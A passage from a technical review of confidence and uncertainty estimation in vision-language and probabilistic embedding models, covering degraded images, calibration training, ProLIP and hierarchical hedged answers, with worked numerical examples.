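On the original photographs, only one of the 100 answers was wrong, so the 0.92 means only that about 91 of the 99 right answers had a higher token probability than that one. Ferdous estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 100 answers at random from the same 100, with replacement. About 37 percent of such draws omit the error and the rest only repeat it, so the resulting interval, 0.86 to 0.97, doesn't indicate how a second error would have ranked.

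Ferdous names four conditions in which the intervals for stated confidence and token probability do not overlap and calls the difference statistically robust, but each of these conditions has only one error. The same results contain better evidence from severe motion blur, moderate low light, and moderate and severe loss of resolution, where the intervals also do not overlap and each condition has between five and eight errors. These errors may not be independent, since every condition uses the same 100 photographs and one difficult dish could account for several of them. Still, token probability clearly does better in these conditions. Stated confidence does badly because the model gives nearly all its answers the same value.

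Severe low light causes many errors, and neither stated confidence nor token probability works well there. Accuracy fell by 0.77 from its value on the original photographs, while stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and token probability by 0.057. Token probability also failed for SmolVLM, with an AUROC of 0.54.

Ferdous applied temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5, fitted on undamaged photographs, which turns a stated confidence of 0.90 into about 0.99. This cut the calibration error on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light.

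### The effects of size and precision

A day later, Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, repeated the test with two sizes of Qwen2-VL and two levels of numerical precision. Storing each of a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 lets a larger model fit on the same graphics card, at the cost of rounding errors. These are averages over the 19 conditions:

| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
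|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a stated number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Rounding the small model's parameters barely changed its accuracy but made its token probabilities much worse at detecting errors. It also made the model leave its stated confidence out of about a third of its replies. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.61, but the two figures cover different sets of answers, so they aren't directly comparable.

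The larger model always gave a number, but its stated confidence was still a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60 or lower in eight of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of darkness. Between the two 4-bit models, the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities grew from 0.19 in the smaller model to 0.29 in the larger, and Ferdous concludes that the gap widens with size. But the 16-bit version of the small model had a gap of 0.39, so the widening may have occurred because rounding damaged the small model's token probabilities. Settling this would require testing a 16-bit version of the larger, 7B model.

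Token probability was more useful in the larger model, even in low light. Ferdous chose a threshold that accepted 90 percent of the answers on undamaged photographs and applied it to the other conditions. In severe low light, 39 of the 7B model's answers cleared the threshold, and all of them were right. But the threshold also rejected 61 answers, about 41 of which were right. And because only 39 answers were accepted, their true error rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

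The follow-up also casts doubt on the first study's most striking number, the 16-bit 2B model's 22 percent accuracy in severe low light. With the same prompt and the same method of damaging images, the model was right on 60 percent of the photographs in the follow-up. Neither paper explains the difference. The follow-up gave credit for replies that named the right dish without following the requested format, which could have raised the score. But only about 1 percent of this model's replies, at most 28 of 1,900, lacked a confidence, so replies consisting of a bare dish name can't explain all 38 extra correct answers. They also can't explain why the model made about 142 errors in the other 18 conditions of the follow-up, compared with 65 in the first study. Some other part of the set-up probably changed, perhaps the wrong dish names offered as options. Until someone finds the cause, the safest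 conclusion is that severe darkness greatly reduces the model's accuracy but barely changes its stated confidence.

### Other models, including the frontier

Confidence also responds too little to damage in other image tests. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), mean confidence stayed almost level as noise increased and accuracy fell sharply. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested models on degraded medical images and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with severity in every model. The paper describes this as growing overconfidence, which doesn't necessarily mean that the models became surer, since the gap also grows when confidence stays the same and accuracy falls.

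The evidence on proprietary models is older or less direct. According to Ferdous's summary, a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues found that GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident as noise, blur or compression increased. All three models are now several generations old.

Dang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models on ordinary benchmark images. On MMBench, a general test, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.91 for its token probability. But on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, stated confidence did better than token probability for at least four of the five open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, the AUROC was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.32 for token probability, so its wrong answers usually had higher token probabilities than its right ones.

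One of the GPT-4o results looks like a scoring error. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, its token probability had a calibration error of 0.55. Its accuracy, inferred from the precision-recall scores in the same table, was only about 21 percent, compared with about 79 percent for the much smaller MiniCPM-V 2.6. A mistake in matching GPT-4o's answers to the options would explain this better than a real failure on diagrams, so the result should not count as evidence about the model's confidence.

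*ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers more recent language models and finds that larger ones usually score better than smaller ones from the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at its standard setting. Higher accuracy may explain part of these differences. The scores also don't measure how confidence changes when an image gets worse. Sound 2026 measurements of that in frontier models are hard to find, and results from two-billion-parameter models are a poor substitute.

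### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about a correct reading. A single confidence score can't distinguish these. Xiao and colleagues therefore train a model to write a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and to state one confidence for what it saw and another for how it reasoned. They combine the two with a harmonic mean:

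Φ = 2 · c_vis · c_reas / (c_vis + c_reas)

If the visual confidence is 0.5 and the reasoning confidence is 0.9, their harmonic mean is 0.9/1.4 = 0.64, while their ordinary average is 0.70. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, which makes sense because good reasoning can't make up for a badly misread picture. It differs from the probability that both steps succeeded, which is 0.45 if the description has a 0.5 chance of being right and the reasoning then has a 0.9 chance.

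The training has to supply a target for the visual confidence, because nobody has labelled which descriptions are correct. Xiao and colleagues estimate one from two measurements:

1. They hide 80 percent of the image patches at random and measure how much the probabilities of the tokens in the description change, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
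2. They compute the average token entropy H of the description with the full image. A low value means that the model strongly favours particular words.

The visual certainty is then log D − log H, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two descriptions both have an entropy of 0.3, but hiding the patches produces a divergence of 0.6 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Their scores are 0.69 and −1.79. The second scores lower because the model would have written nearly the same words without most of the picture.

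Xiao and colleagues turn the scores into targets between 0 and 1 by subtracting the training batch's average, dividing by its standard deviation and applying an S-shaped function. If the average were 0 and the standard deviation 1, the two targets would be 0.67 and 0.14. An average description gets a target of 0.5, however good the batch is. The model therefore learns to use visual confidence to rank descriptions, and a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such descriptions are correct.

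The reward has three weighted parts:

reward = λ₁ · y − λ₂ · (Φ − y)² − λ₃ · (c_vis − target)²

The first part rewards a right answer, the second penalises a combined confidence that doesn't match the outcome, and the third penalises a visual confidence far from its target. With the confidences of 0.5 and 0.9 above, a wrong answer and a target of 0.14, the penalty before weighting is 0.41 for the combined confidence and 0.13 for the visual confidence. When the model does badly, training also adjusts the penalty for each word of the description by up to 10 percent, so that words with low visual certainty count more.

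The training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763, averaged over 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and scientific reasoning. RLCR, which uses a single score, reached 0.167 and 0.694. Most of the gain over RLCR came from the visual target, since a version of RLCR with two scores but no visual target had a calibration error of 0.164 and a slightly lower AUROC than the single-score version.

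Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of mathematics problems without changing the questions. A well-behaved confidence should then collapse:

| | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The original model was about 70 percent confident in its answers even when the picture was missing. VL-Calibration lowered that confidence a great deal. The test shows that the trained model's confidence depends on whether there is a picture, but it doesn't show that confidence falls by the right amount when the picture is somewhat blurred.

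### Whether the score depends on the written reasoning

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that such scores depend little on what the model has written before them. They ran several tests on the original Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration.

They first replaced one part of the model's text (the description, the reasoning or the answer) with a different version and compared the probabilities of the confidence scores before and after. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and counted values up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. When the description changed, confidence was nearly unchanged in about 40 percent of cases for the 4B version of the original model and 82 to 90 percent for VL-Calibration. Changing the reasoning had a larger effect, leaving confidence nearly unchanged in 18 to 23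 percent of cases for the original model and 34 to 48 percent for VL-Calibration.

These percentages overstate the contrast between the models. VL-Calibration gives two scores, and Yang and colleagues average their divergences. If a new description produces a divergence of 0.2 in the visual score and none in the reasoning score, which is how separate scores should behave, the average is 0.1 and the case counts as nearly unchanged. The 0.1 limit also allows large changes in expected confidence. If a model shifts from 90 percent on "9" and 10 percent on "2" to 60 percent on "9" and 40 percent on "2", the divergence is only 0.09, but the expected confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.62.

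Another test avoids both problems. Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to everything it had written and compared its expected confidence with and without the block. If the model relied on its own reasoning to support its confidence, the block should have lowered that confidence. Expected confidence fell by an average of 0.043 (4B) and 0.079 (8B) for the original models, but rose slightly for VL-Calibration, by 0.012 and 0.018.

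Errors inserted into the text also had small effects. A second model either changed one detail in a correct description, such as a number or a colour, or added one mistake to the reasoning. A simple rule changed the answer. On average, these errors lowered confidence by 0.059 in the original 4B model and 0.053 in VL-Calibration, and by 0.084 and 0.065 in the 8B versions. Of the three kinds of error, those in the description had the smallest effect.

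Finally, Yang and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", measured confidence just before each phrase and at the end of its sentence, and found no systematic fall in confidence. This is the least persuasive of their results, because a model that rechecks its work may be about to correct a mistake, so its confidence needn't fall, and because the phrases may be a habit of style.

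These results show that neither model's confidence comes from a careful review of its own text. The confidence could still depend on the image, which stayed available along with the question in all of these tests. For example, a model might state low confidence about a blurred warbler because of the blur, whatever it wrote in its description. The missing-image test suggests that VL-Calibration uses the image in some way. An irrelevant error inserted into the description is also little reason to lower confidence in a correct answer. The visual score, however, is meant to rate the model's perception, so a false description should lower it.

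When a model gives a vague answer, a low visual score is a hint that the image is hard for the model, but it is not evidence that the model is uncertain about a particular detail. To test how much the score depends on the image, a tester could replace a sharp photograph with a blurred one while keeping the written description and reasoning fixed.

### Offering "unknown" as an answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, added an "unknown" option to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They blacked out 75 percent of the image, blended the image with 75 percent random noise, or removed it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of seven open models chose "unknown". The last column gives each model's accuracy on POPE, a benchmark of such questions, when the images had heavy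 noise and the model had to answer yes or no.

| Model | Normal | 75% black | 75% noise | No image | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 5 | 81 | 0 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 9 | 78 | 0 | 54 |
| Molmo 7B | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 71 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |

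Most of the models almost never chose "unknown". The two that often chose it for noisy images were also the least accurate on them, which is the desired pattern. But these two never chose it when there was no image, even though the right answer was then impossible to determine. They may have learned to treat visible static as a sign that an image is unreadable, but not to treat a missing image the same way.

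The results with black covering are harder to criticise. The models were still right on 76 to 81 percent of the POPE questions, because a quarter of a photograph often reveals enough of the scene. Whether "unknown" is the better choice depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and "unknown" scores zero, the model should answer whenever its probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 0.75. With no penalty, it should always answer. A test that doesn't state the penalty therefore measures the model's tendency to answer as well as its uncertainty.

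### Refusal is not the same as doubt

In the missing-image condition, the models were uncertain but usually answered anyway. Lan and colleagues compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first token of the answer and found little preference for either, yet the models gave a definite answer nearly every time.

A model can also refuse to answer even when it is not uncertain. For example, its training may discourage it from naming a person in a sharp photograph even if it has recognised the face. A refusal caused by poor image quality may follow an all-or-nothing rule. In Wang and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 12B may have refused poor photographs because of a general response to blur, without spreading support across particular answers.

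A reply of "I don't know" can also leave out a useful preference among the possible answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, this reply corresponds to a confidence of 25 percent. On questions meant to be unknowable, strong models defaulted to that value even though their guesses were right far more than 25 percent of the time. In the warbler example, a model could likewise decline to name the species even though its guesses would be well above chance.

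Refusals also distort measured calibration. Ferdous reports that in Borszukovszki and colleagues' study, models that refused more often were better calibrated. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, for a calibration error of 0.30. If it refuses 30 of the questions it would have got wrong, it gets 60 of the remaining 70 right and the error falls to 0.04. The refusals are useful, but the model still states 0.9 for every answer it gives. A tester should therefore report the refusal rate with the calibration error and check whether refusals become gradually more common as the image gets worse.

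## Models trained to output a spread

Designers can give a network a separate output for its spread instead of relying on a confidence that the model writes. They train this output with a loss that penalises spreads that are too small or too large. The resulting number is easy to read, but its meaning depends on the loss, and most such losses raise the spread for anything that makes the target hard to predict.

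### A mean and a variance

In depth estimation, a network looks at a photograph and predicts how far away each pixel's surface is. Kendall and Gal (2017) helped popularise a version that outputs two numbers for each pixel, a mean depth μ and a variance σ². If y is the true depth, the loss (leaving out a constant) is:

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ · log σ²

The first term penalises errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. The second term penalises large variances, so the network can't avoid a penalty by predicting a large variance for every input.

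Suppose the squared error at a certain kind of pixel averages 4. The average loss for a variance v is then 2/v + ½ · log v, which is 2.00 at v = 1, 1.19 at v = 4 and 1.51 at v = 16. The derivative, −2/v² + 1/(2v), is zero at v = 4. The best variance always equals the expected squared error, whatever causes the error.

The variance that best fits the training data includes all of the model's error, whatever the cause. Fog might make the true depth vary around a correct mean with a variance of 4 square metres. Or the depth might be clear from the image, but the network has never learned to handle glass walls and is always off by 2 metres. The best variance is 4 square metres in both cases. Because the variance is fitted only to errors on the training data, a network that has memorised its training images, and so makes almost no errors on them, learns tiny variances and stays overconfident on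 new images.

A variance also can't describe two separate possibilities. If a pixel on the edge of an object is equally likely to be 2 or 10 metres away, the best mean is 6 and the best variance is 16. The predicted distribution then peaks at 6 metres, where there is nothing.

Newer models apply the same idea to other targets, and some output an interval instead of a variance. *BEiTScore++* (2026) rates how well a caption fits an image and uses quantile regression to put an interval around the rating. Quantile regression does not assume that errors follow a bell curve. To train a network to predict a 90th percentile, for example, the loss adds 0.9 for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. The intervals widened when the images had blur, noise, hidden patches or elastic warping, and changed little when the colours did. But warping erases little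 of the picture, so some of the widening may come from the images looking unfamiliar.

### Regions instead of points

CLIP, a widely used model, has one encoder for images and another for text. They are trained to give matching images and captions embeddings that point in similar directions. Each embedding is a single point, which is a problem for a caption such as "a train" that matches thousands of different photographs. A probabilistic embedding replaces the point with a distribution, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance in each dimension. The distribution is narrow for a specific caption and wide for a general one.

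To compare two regions, a model can use the expected squared distance between a random point from each. In one dimension, the difference between two independent points has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so adding up the dimensions gives:

E‖Z₁ − Z₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + V₁ + V₂

Here V is a region's variance summed over all dimensions. Suppose a warbler photograph has V = 0.01, and two captions both have centres at a squared distance of 0.30 from the photograph's centre. "A golden-winged warbler on a birch twig" has V = 0.02 and "a bird" has V = 0.40. The expected squared distances are 0.33 and 0.71, so the general caption is a worse match even though it is true. When the model ranks photographs for one caption, the caption's variance adds the same amount to every distance, so it doesn't affect the order.

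### How ProLIP learns its variances

*Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProLIP, which learns such regions from about a billion image-caption pairs. Each of its two encoders receives an extra "uncertainty token" with the input. A linear layer converts the output at this token into the logarithm of the variance in each of 768 dimensions. The output at another special token becomes the mean, scaled to length 1. Training starts with a variance of about 0.00005 per dimension, or 0.035 in total. The uncertainty token adds about 0.3 million parameters to a model of 150 million, compared with 20.7 million for an earlier design.

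The main loss, the pairwise contrastive loss, trains the model to predict whether an image and a caption belong together. With S for the logistic function and two learned constants a and b, the predicted probability of a match is:

P(match) = S( a · (μ_image · μ_caption − ½ (V_image + V_caption)) + b )

The expression inside the inner brackets is 1 minus half the expected squared distance. Greater variance on either side therefore lowers the probability of a match.

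This can help because the training labels are incomplete. Suppose "a train" fits five photographs equally well, but only one is labeled as its match. The loss is lowest if the model gives each a probability of 0.2. With invented constants a = 10 and b = −5 and a similarity of 0.6 between the means, the probability without any variance would be 0.73. A total variance of 0.48 lowers it to 0.2. Chun and colleagues report that in COCO Caption, a standard set of captioned photographs, more than 80 percent of the correct pairings are labeled as wrong.

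The pairwise loss, however, doesn't determine whether images or captions should have larger variances overall. It depends only on the sum of the image's and the caption's variances, so adding 0.1 to every image's variance and subtracting 0.1 from every caption's would leave the loss unchanged.

The inclusion loss fills this gap with two demands, that a caption's region should include its image's region and that the region of a masked input should include that of the complete one. For the second demand, ProLIP hides 75 percent of the words or image patches in an eighth of the training pairs. Inclusion of region 1 in region 2 is measured by:

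H = log ∫ p₁(x)² p₂(x) dx − log ∫ p₁(x) p₂(x)² dx

Squaring a density emphasises its peak, and a positive H is meant to indicate that region 2 covers region 1. For one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and variances of 1 and 4, H is 0.49. The loss is −log S(c · H), where c is a large constant such as 1,000, so it penalises a negative H heavily and a positive one very little.

A positive H is evidence that one distribution is wider than the other, but it does not establish that one region lies inside the other. In one dimension, the sign of H depends only on which distribution is wider. If the same two Gaussians are 10 units apart and barely overlap, H rises to 6.05. According to the paper's appendix, the inclusion test gives negative values when neither distribution includes the other, but this can't hold in both directions, because swapping the two only reverses the sign of H.

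The last part of the training loss, the information-bottleneck term, keeps the variances from shrinking to nothing. For each dimension, it adds a small multiple of:

½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²)

With a mean of zero, this is 0 at a variance of 1, 1.81 at 0.01 and 4.11 at 0.0001.

Small training runs show how much the inclusion loss decides. These are the average variances with different parts of it switched on:

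| Inclusion demands in training | Images | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.075 |
| Masked inputs wider than complete ones | 0.332 | 0.061 |
| Captions wider than images | 0.008 | 0.232 |
| Both | 0.009 | 0.225 |

Without the loss term that requires captions to have a wider spread than images, the spread for images was more than four times that for captions. Adding the term reversed this, even though its weight in the total loss was only 0.0000001, which a constant of 1,000 inside the term partly offsets. The finding that captions are more uncertain than images therefore results largely from a design choice.

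### Short captions and masked images

More general captions usually have larger variances. Chun and colleagues tested this on HierarCaps, in which each image has four captions that run from general to specific, for example from "water sports" to "kite surfer in the air on top of a red board". In 90.0 percent of neighbouring pairs, the more general caption had the larger variance. The figure was 92.3 percent for the two most specific levels and 78.2 percent for the two most general. Shorter captions also tended to have larger variances, but length doesn't fully explain the variance, since a long string of garbled search terms about invoice templates also had a large one.

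ProLIP is explicitly trained to give wider distributions to captions with missing words, which could explain this result. But Ju, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere*, found the same pattern without training for it. Their method, AsymVLM, leaves CLIP's image embeddings as points and trains a small extra network to turn each caption into a distribution.

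They also used the width of general captions to identify pictures that fit none of ten categories, by adding "a photo" as an eleventh option. A wide caption is a moderately good match for everything, so it is chosen only when no specific caption is close. The method assigned 58.7 percent of pictures from outside the ten categories to "a photo" and correctly classified 85.7 percent of those inside them. With the same extra option, CLIP's own embeddings assigned only 0.9 percent of the outside pictures to "a photo" and correctly classified 88.8 percent of the inside ones.

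For images, the evidence is much weaker. Chun and colleagues cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto a blank background and compared each result with the original. More than 70 percent passed the inclusion test, but the average variance was 0.015 for the most reduced images and 0.014 for the originals. Covering the centre of ImageNet photographs had a similarly small effect, with average uncertainty rising from 0.0148 to 0.0153 and accuracy falling from 74.6 to 73.2 percent as the covered share rose from 0 to 10 percent.

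The variance can also rise very little when accuracy collapses. After one step of adversarial noise (noise computed to mislead a model), accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs fell from 72.9 to 20.0 percent, while the average uncertainty rose only from 0.0147 to 0.0149. After 40 steps, accuracy was 2.5 percent and the average uncertainty was 0.0190. Such noise needn't make a picture more ambiguous to a person, so a measure of ambiguity in the image needn't rise, but a measure of the model's chance of being wrong should rise as accuracy falls.

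ProLIP accepts at most 64 text tokens, too few for detailed descriptions. *LongProLIP* (Chun, 2025) raised the limit to 256 by stretching the embeddings that mark each token's position and training further on long captions. For a version of ProLIP trained on 12.8 billion examples, this raised average retrieval accuracy on long descriptions from 65.4 to 91.3 percent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.6 to 69.5 percent. Mixing short captions into the further training kept ImageNet accuracy at 74.6 percent, but retrieval accuracy on long descriptions then reached only 77.5 percent.

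Further training on long captions alone did far more damage to a version of ProLIP with less initial training, cutting its ImageNet accuracy from 67.8 to 3.7 percent. CLIP lost only 3.9 points in the same test. Chun suspects that the weaker model had not yet learned its variances well and that the new training disrupted them. The experiments measured retrieval and classification, so they don't test this explanation or whether the model assigns a narrower region to a 200-token description than to a short one.

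### A general caption and a blurred image

The text "A photo" gets a wide region because it is true of many images, even though its meaning is clear. A blurred photograph of a warbler could also get a wide region, but because the evidence fits several species when only one of them was there. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) groups both cases together when it describes the variance of a probabilistic embedding as expressing that the input is "blurred, occluded, or polysemous".

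A total variance can't distinguish a blurred image from a vague caption, because both can produce the same total. ProLIP's 768 separate variances could in principle distinguish them. A blurred warbler might have high variance only in the directions that separate species, and "a photo" in nearly all directions. But the pairwise loss uses only the sum, so it doesn't train the model to put the variance in the right directions. Chun and colleagues also use the sum whenever they report an input's uncertainty.

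The captions used in training also affect an image's variance. If each caption lists everything in the picture, an image with few objects may get the larger variance, because its caption has few details to specify. A crowded image gets the larger variance if each caption mentions a different object, because more captions fit it. Neither effect depends on how clearly the picture shows its contents. In ProLIP, the images with the largest variance include sharp pictures of a single clock or book on a white background, which could be captioned with a product name, a description of the product or the title on the cover.

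This produces opposite results on two standard tests. On handwritten digits, the correlation between image variance and accuracy was −0.98, so ProLIP did worse on images with higher variance. On ImageNet, the correlation was +0.98. (Correlations this strong were presumably calculated across groups of images, not individual ones.) The low-variance ImageNet photographs tend to be busy scenes, which fit few captions but are hard to sort into one category. Keeping only low-variance images would therefore raise accuracy on digits but lower it on ImageNet.

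Ju and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every image shows one identifiable object, which excludes blur. Retrieval accuracy fell as the predicted uncertainty rose when they put the distributions on captions, but not when they put them on images.

When a photograph is compared with a blurred copy of itself, a rise in variance can't come from a difference in subject, because the scene is the same. It could still come from a change in which captions fit, for example if "a blurry photo" now applies. Separate predictions for parts of an image are more informative than a single number for the whole. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* describes a model that takes some clear patches as input and predicts a spread for each hidden region, so its uncertainty can vary across the image. For the warbler, this could separate uncertainty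 about a hidden wing patch from uncertainty about the background.

### When a learned spread is provably correct

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) prove in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* that training on pairs can recover the right amount of uncertainty under strict conditions. They assume that a hidden point on a sphere describes everything that matters about a scene. A process that may lose information, such as blurring or cropping, turns the point into an image. The correct output for an image is the posterior, meaning the probability of each hidden point given the image.

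For each image, the network predicts a distribution, described by a direction and a concentration κ that is high when the distribution is narrow. During training, it receives pairs of images from nearby hidden points and images from random points. It draws 512 samples from each predicted distribution to estimate how likely two images are to form a true pair. The loss is lowest only if this probability is right for every pair. The probability depends only on the two concentrations and the angle between the two directions, so if it is right for every pair, all the predicted concentrations and directions must be correct, apart from a rotation of the whole sphere.

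The proof assumes that:

- hidden points are spread evenly over the sphere
- each posterior has one peak and is equally wide in all directions
- the designer knows how close the points in a true pair are
- the number of random images for comparison is unlimited, and training finds the best solution

The assumption of a single peak fails for an ambiguous figure, which has more than one distinct interpretation. If a photograph hides only the wing patch, the species is uncertain but the background is not, so the assumption of equal width fails too.

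Kirchhof and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known posteriors. The rank correlation between predicted and true concentration was 0.82 for ambiguous inputs and 0.64 for clear ones, where the predictions were also strongly overconfident. On a common measure of spread, the correlation fell modestly when the true posteriors did not have the assumed shape, from 0.75 to 0.70 with a Gaussian and 0.66 with a more sharply peaked distribution.

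The researchers could compare the predicted spread on photographs only with indirect signs of ambiguity. The spread correlated at 0.68 with how much of an image they had cropped away, and at 0.29 with disagreement among the people who labeled CIFAR-10H. The second correlation falls within the 0.24 to 0.35 range that Singh and Pakrashi found for ordinary classifiers. The crop correlation is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same measure on other images to choose when to stop training.

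Their comparison with two older losses gives a better reason for caution:

| Loss | Known concentration | Human disagreement | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchhof and colleagues' loss | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Hedged instance embeddings | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the synthetic data, hedged instance embeddings completely failed to recover the known concentrations, but they did as well as the new loss on photographs. The expected likelihood kernel was best on the synthetic data and worst on photographs. A spread's good correlation with cropping or human votes is therefore poor evidence that it is a correct posterior.

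Chun and colleagues cite the theorem in support of probabilistic embeddings, but it doesn't directly apply to ProLIP, which uses Gaussians and a different loss and treats many correct pairs as wrong. The theorem also doesn't separate generality from doubt. The input "a photo" would leave the hidden point almost completely undetermined, so the correct output would be a very low concentration.

The learned regions still help show which possibilities a spread covers. Kirchhof and colleagues take the region that should contain the hidden point with 95 percent probability and retrieve the images whose centres lie inside it. For a clear picture, the retrieved images come from one category, while for an ambiguous one they may include both cats and dogs. With a blurred photo of a warbler, a tester could check whether the region holds several plausible species or a random mixture of birds.

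### Separate scores for generality and unfamiliarity

*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measures generality directly. It trains a model to estimate how common each combination of image and caption embeddings is. For a caption, it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the distribution of images that fit the caption with the distribution of all images. If a caption fits 500 of 1,000 equally common photographs, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. If it fits only 10, the divergence is log 100, or 4.61. The uncertainty score is the negative of the divergence, so it is highest, at zero, for a caption that fits every image.

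This score does not require a single peak. Nautiyal and colleagues tested it by sorting queries into ten groups of increasing uncertainty and checking whether the share of correct top results fell from each group to the next. A rank correlation of −1 means that it fell every time. When CLIP searched for images using captions of flowers, the new score's correlation was −0.98. The correlations for the two versions of Ju and colleagues' method were +0.66 and +0.31, so captions with higher uncertainty tended to produce better results. With another model, SigLIP, all three correlations were between −0.95 and −0.99. The new score was the only one with a negative correlation in all 16 settings, though not always the strongest. When CLIP searched using photographs from Flickr30k, the new score's correlation was −0.52, compared with −0.86 for an older method with a single peak.

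A second score measures unfamiliarity, and is high when few training images resemble the input or when those that do rarely belong to the category the model chose. Rejecting the 90 percent of images with the highest scores gave the best accuracy on the remaining 10 percent in seven of ten settings. A blurred image of a warbler might score high because blurred birds were rare in the training data, even if the blur hid nothing important.

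Neither result tests doubt about what an image shows. When the query was an image, Nautiyal and colleagues used the uncertainty of the caption it retrieved rather than the image's own. Their formula can also be applied to an image, to measure how far it narrows down the captions that could go with it. But a blurred warbler and a sharp clock on a white background could both fit many captions, and the score would then fail to distinguish them, as ProLIP's variance does.

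## Answering at a coarser level when the details are in doubt

A classifier's label probabilities show which labels are possible, whereas a learned variance gives only the size of a spread. A system can use these probabilities with a label hierarchy to give a broader answer that is more likely to be right. The hierarchy is a tree with the finest labels, such as species, at the bottom and the categories that contain them above. A rule outside the network decides how broad the answer should be.

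### From doubtful species to a confident "bird"

Suppose a classifier with four labels gives a photograph these probabilities: golden-winged warbler 0.42, blue-winged warbler 0.38, robin 0.12 and cat 0.08. The probability of each category is again the sum over the labels inside it:

| Answer | Labels it includes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Golden-winged warbler | 1 | 0.42 |
| Warbler | 2 | 0.80 |
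| Bird | 3 | 0.92 |
| Animal | 4 | 1.00 |

For the same network and photograph, a rule that requires a probability of at least 0.9 returns "bird". Lowering the threshold to 0.75 returns "warbler", and lowering it to 0.4 returns "golden-winged warbler".

Here the classifier returns "bird" because its support is spread across labels, which is not always why a vision-language model writes "bird" in free text. But the answer doesn't show how that support was distributed. If the classifier gave 0.80 to the golden-winged warbler and nothing to the blue-winged, with the other two labels unchanged, the 0.9 rule would still return "bird", even though the classifier strongly favoured one species. Anyone with access to the label probabilities should therefore record them with the answer.

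### How DARTS trades accuracy for specificity

Always answering "animal" would never be wrong in this example, so accuracy alone is a poor target. In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause and colleagues therefore gave each correct answer a reward that depends on how many labels it rules out. If the hierarchy has N finest labels and the answer v includes n_v of them, the reward is:

r_v = log₂ N − log₂ n_v

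In the example, a correct answer scores 2 for a species, 1 for "warbler", 0.415 for "bird" and 0 for "animal". A wrong answer scores 0, and "bird" is correct for any bird.

Their algorithm, DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search), looks for the rule with the highest average reward among those that reach a chosen accuracy. It adds the same number λ to every reward, multiplies by the probability p_v of each answer, and picks the answer with the highest result:

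(r_v + λ) · p_v

| λ | Golden-winged warbler | Warbler | Bird | Animal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0 | Golden-winged warbler |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Warbler |
| 4 | 2.52 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 4.00 | Bird |
| 5 | 2.94 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.00 | Animal |

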